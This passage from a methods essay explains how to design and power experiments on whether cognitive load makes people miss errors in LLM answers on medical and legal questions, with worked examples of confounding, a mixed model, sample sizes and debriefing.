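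Researchers can reasonably make half of the LLM answers in an experiment faulty, since this provides plenty of data on both hits and false alarms. The hit rate will then apply only to readers who meet that many errors. To learn how load affects people who expect few errors, researchers can give another group a set with one faulty answer in eight and compare the effect of load in the two groups.

### Why adjusting for load can mislead

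Suppose that researchers test a layout that puts a source beside every claim. The sources directly raise detection by 6 percentage points, but the extra text adds load, which lowers detection by 4. A hospital that adopted the layout would gain the total effect of 2 points.

If the researchers compare only readers who report the same load, or include load in a regression, they remove the 4-point loss caused by the added load and report an effect of 6 points. That is the effect the layout would have if it didn't raise load, but the hospital's doctors can't use the layout without the added load.

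Even the 6 is correct only if nothing else affects both load and detection, and readers' knowledge of the subject probably affects both. In the invented figures below, half of the readers know the subject. The layout adds one unit of load, a lack of knowledge adds another, and each unit lowers detection by 4 points. A lack of knowledge also lowers detection by a further 20 points.

| Reader | Plain layout | New layout |
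|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject | Load 0, detection 60% | Load 1, detection 62% |
| Doesn't know the subject | Load 1, detection 36% | Load 2, detection 38% |

The new layout helps both knowledgeable and ignorant readers by 2 points. But the only groups with equal loads are knowledgeable readers with the new layout and ignorant readers with the plain one. These groups differ by 26 points, and a researcher who compares them will attribute the difference to the layout when it comes mostly from knowledge.

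The bias can also go the other way. Careful readers may report higher load because they check more, as the medical students who caught prescribing errors may have done. If carefulness adds one unit of load and directly raises detection by 20 points, the same comparison gives −14, which would make a helpful layout look harmful.

Researchers can measure participants' knowledge beforehand and account for it, but they are unlikely to measure every such cause. Others might include sleep, interest in the question or a recent dispute with a landlord. Random assignment balances these causes between the two layouts on average, but grouping participants by their load afterwards can undo that balance.

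The timing of the rating causes a further problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants rated mental demand, effort and frustration after the whole task, and the researchers averaged the three ratings. This average can show whether one group found the session more taxing than another, but not how heavy the load was when a person accepted a particular piece of wrong advice. The ratings may also be partly a result of the judgements, since participants had already made them.

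Researchers should therefore report the total effect of the layout as the main result and load as a second outcome. To test whether load explains the effect, they have to vary load, for example by giving half the readers of each layout a memory task. If the new layout helps under a light load but not under a heavy one, its effect depends on load, which researchers could not have learned by adjusting for load statistically.

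### A worked design

Shaw and Nave's experiments in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* already include several of the features such a study needs. The researchers gave seven reasoning puzzles to 359 people, of whom 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot that was randomly set to give a right or a wrong answer to each puzzle. Because any puzzle could come with either kind of answer, puzzle difficulty couldn't explain the difference in accuracy between the two. People working alone got 45.8% right, while people with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The group without a chatbot lets us divide the 39.5-point gap into 25.2 points of help from right answers and 14.3 points of harm from wrong ones.

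*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainees in breast imaging, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI system's incorrect suggestion. Some trainees might have given the same answer without that suggestion.

Shaw and Nave also report that when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. That figure leaves out the puzzles for which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total, so it covers only those who chose to seek help, while the accuracy figures include everyone. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a second experiment gave half of its 485 participants a 30-second limit per puzzle. Participants still adopted the chatbot's answers uncritically under time pressure, but these puzzles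 require reasoning rather than checking a drug reference or a statute.

An experiment on medical and legal answers could work as follows:

1. The researchers write eight medical and eight legal questions, each with a sound and a faulty answer of equal length. Pharmacists, doctors and housing lawyers confirm which version is right.
2. Lay participants report any medical or legal training. Within each level of training, a computer assigns them at random to a heavy or a light load.
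3. Every participant reads one answer to each question, in random order. Eight answers are faulty, four on each subject. Half of the participants get the faulty version of a given question and half get the sound one.
4. Before each answer, people with a heavy load memorise six consonants and people with a light load memorise one. Both groups recall them after their judgement, so the procedure differs only in the number of letters. The sessions take place in a laboratory, where nobody can write the letters down.
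5. Participants have two minutes for each answer and can open a fixed set of pages, including the government's deposit guidance and a drug reference.
6. They call the answer sound or faulty, or choose "can't tell". If they call it faulty, they mark the sentence and correct it.
7. They rate mental demand and effort separately after every fourth answer. The researchers use these ratings to compare the two groups, and don't adjust the main result for them.

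Reading and judging 16 answers takes at most 32 minutes. To also measure how much harm the faulty answers do, the researchers need a third group that answers the same questions without an LLM.

The analysis has to allow for the fact that each person judges several answers and many people judge each answer. A mixed model does this by estimating the effects of the experiment together with the variation between people and between questions:

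z(P) = β₀ + β₁ · load + β₂ · faulty + β₃ · load · faulty + person + question

P is the chance that a participant calls an answer faulty, and z is the same function as in the formulas for sensitivity and criterion. Load is 0 in the light condition and 1 in the heavy one. "Faulty" is +½ for a faulty answer and −½ for a sound one. The person term is higher for generally suspicious people, and the question term is higher for questions whose answers look doubtful whether they are faulty or sound.

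With this coding, β₂ is the sensitivity under a light load, and β₃ is the change in sensitivity when the load is heavy. β₁ is the negative of the change in the criterion. In the earlier example, where load lowered hits from 70% to 50% and left false alarms at 20%, β₃ would be about −0.52 and β₁ about −0.26.

The terms for people and questions are called random effects because the model treats both as samples from larger populations. Shaw and Nave included both terms. Friedman and colleagues' model had a term for questions but none for people, although some participants were probably more trusting than others. A full model would also let the effect of load differ between questions, since remembering six letters may affect how people assess the two time limits in the deposit answer more than how they assess a simpler claim.

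### How many people does it need?

Suppose that people catch 60% of the errors under a light load and 50% under a heavy one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need this many independent judgements of faulty answers in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

Eight judgements by one person aren't independent, because somebody who catches one error is more likely to catch another. If the correlation between two judgements by the same person is 0.1, the researchers have to multiply the total by 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7, which gives 653 judgements, or about 82 people in each group.

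The calculation assumes that load has the same effect on every question. Suppose instead that it lowers detection by 10 points on average, but that this effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points. To draw a conclusion about medical and legal questions in general, the researchers need more people, and how many depends on the number of questions in the pool. The figures below assume that each participant still judges eight faulty answers:

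| Questions in the pool | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Any number, if the effect doesn't vary | About 82 |
| 32 | About 110 |
| 16 | About 160 |
| 8 | About 4,000 |

With 82 people per group and 16 questions, the chance of detecting the effect falls from 80% to about 63%. Writing more questions is usually cheaper than recruiting more people. With only eight questions, the result depends so much on which ones the researchers wrote that extra participants hardly help.

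Detecting an interaction, meaning a difference between two effects, requires an even larger sample. Suppose the researchers recruit equal numbers of professionals and lay people to test whether load harms one group more. Each group provides half of the data, and the uncertainty in both effects adds to the uncertainty in the difference between them. Before allowing for variation between questions, the researchers would need about 328 people for each load condition to detect a difference of 10 points, four times as many as for an overall effect of load of the same size. For a difference of 5 points, they would need about 1,300 for each condition.

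Comparing medical with legal answers takes fewer people, because everyone judges both and a person's general suspicion cancels out. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two in the effect of load would take about 175 people per condition. Testing for a change in sensitivity also involves an interaction (β₃), so a study with just enough people to detect a fall in hits may have too few to determine whether reduced sensitivity caused it.

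### From the laboratory to a clinic or advice centre

A well-run experiment of this kind could show whether a heavier load causes people to miss more errors, and whether this happens because they get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or because they accept more answers overall. It couldn't show how many errors would get through in a clinic, because that also depends on how often the LLM is wrong, how long the shift is, how serious a mistake would be and whether a colleague reads the answer afterwards.

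In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists were far less accurate when a simulated system's suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. These results don't conflict, and a hospital needs both kinds of evidence, because the experiment measured the effect of wrong advice and the trial measured the overall benefit of a real system within a screening programme.

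Researchers can plant errors in replies to invented messages and have staff review the replies during an ordinary shift, with the usual phone calls and queues. Planting errors in replies to real patients or tenants would put them at risk. A legal advice centre could also give staff protected time for checking LLM drafts on randomly chosen days. Before the letters went out, an auditor would check a sample from both kinds of day, and count and correct the errors that staff had missed.

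Participants in a laboratory need protection too, since some will have read false advice and believed it. Shaw and Nave debriefed everyone after the session. When the answers are medical or legal, the debriefing should give participants the correct information, explain where it comes from and let them take the source home, rather than only announce that some answers were wrong. The experiments on false statements suggest that a tenant who is told only that 30 days is wrong may later remember 30 days.

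She also needs to hear about the sound answers, because she may have rejected one and left with a false belief. A short quiz at the end would show whether she has understood the corrections. People who leave early should get the same information before the whole study ends. The researchers may want to keep the answers secret from future participants, but a person who takes simvastatin can't safely wait that long. Telling participants at the start that some answers contain mistakes makes the study more honest, but it also makes them more suspicious than they would be at home.

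A published report should give readers at least the following:

- whether the researchers varied load, measured it or only propose it as an explanation, and whether their measure covers demand or effort
- how they checked the manipulation, with results for each group
- the full text of every answer, its length and the number of checkable claims
- the share, type and position of the errors, and what participants knew about them
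- which references people could open and how many opened them
- hits, false alarms and "can't tell" responses for each group
- how many people the researchers assigned and excluded in each group, and why
- the numbers of people and questions, and the random effects in the model
- how they debriefed participants and checked that the corrections had worked.
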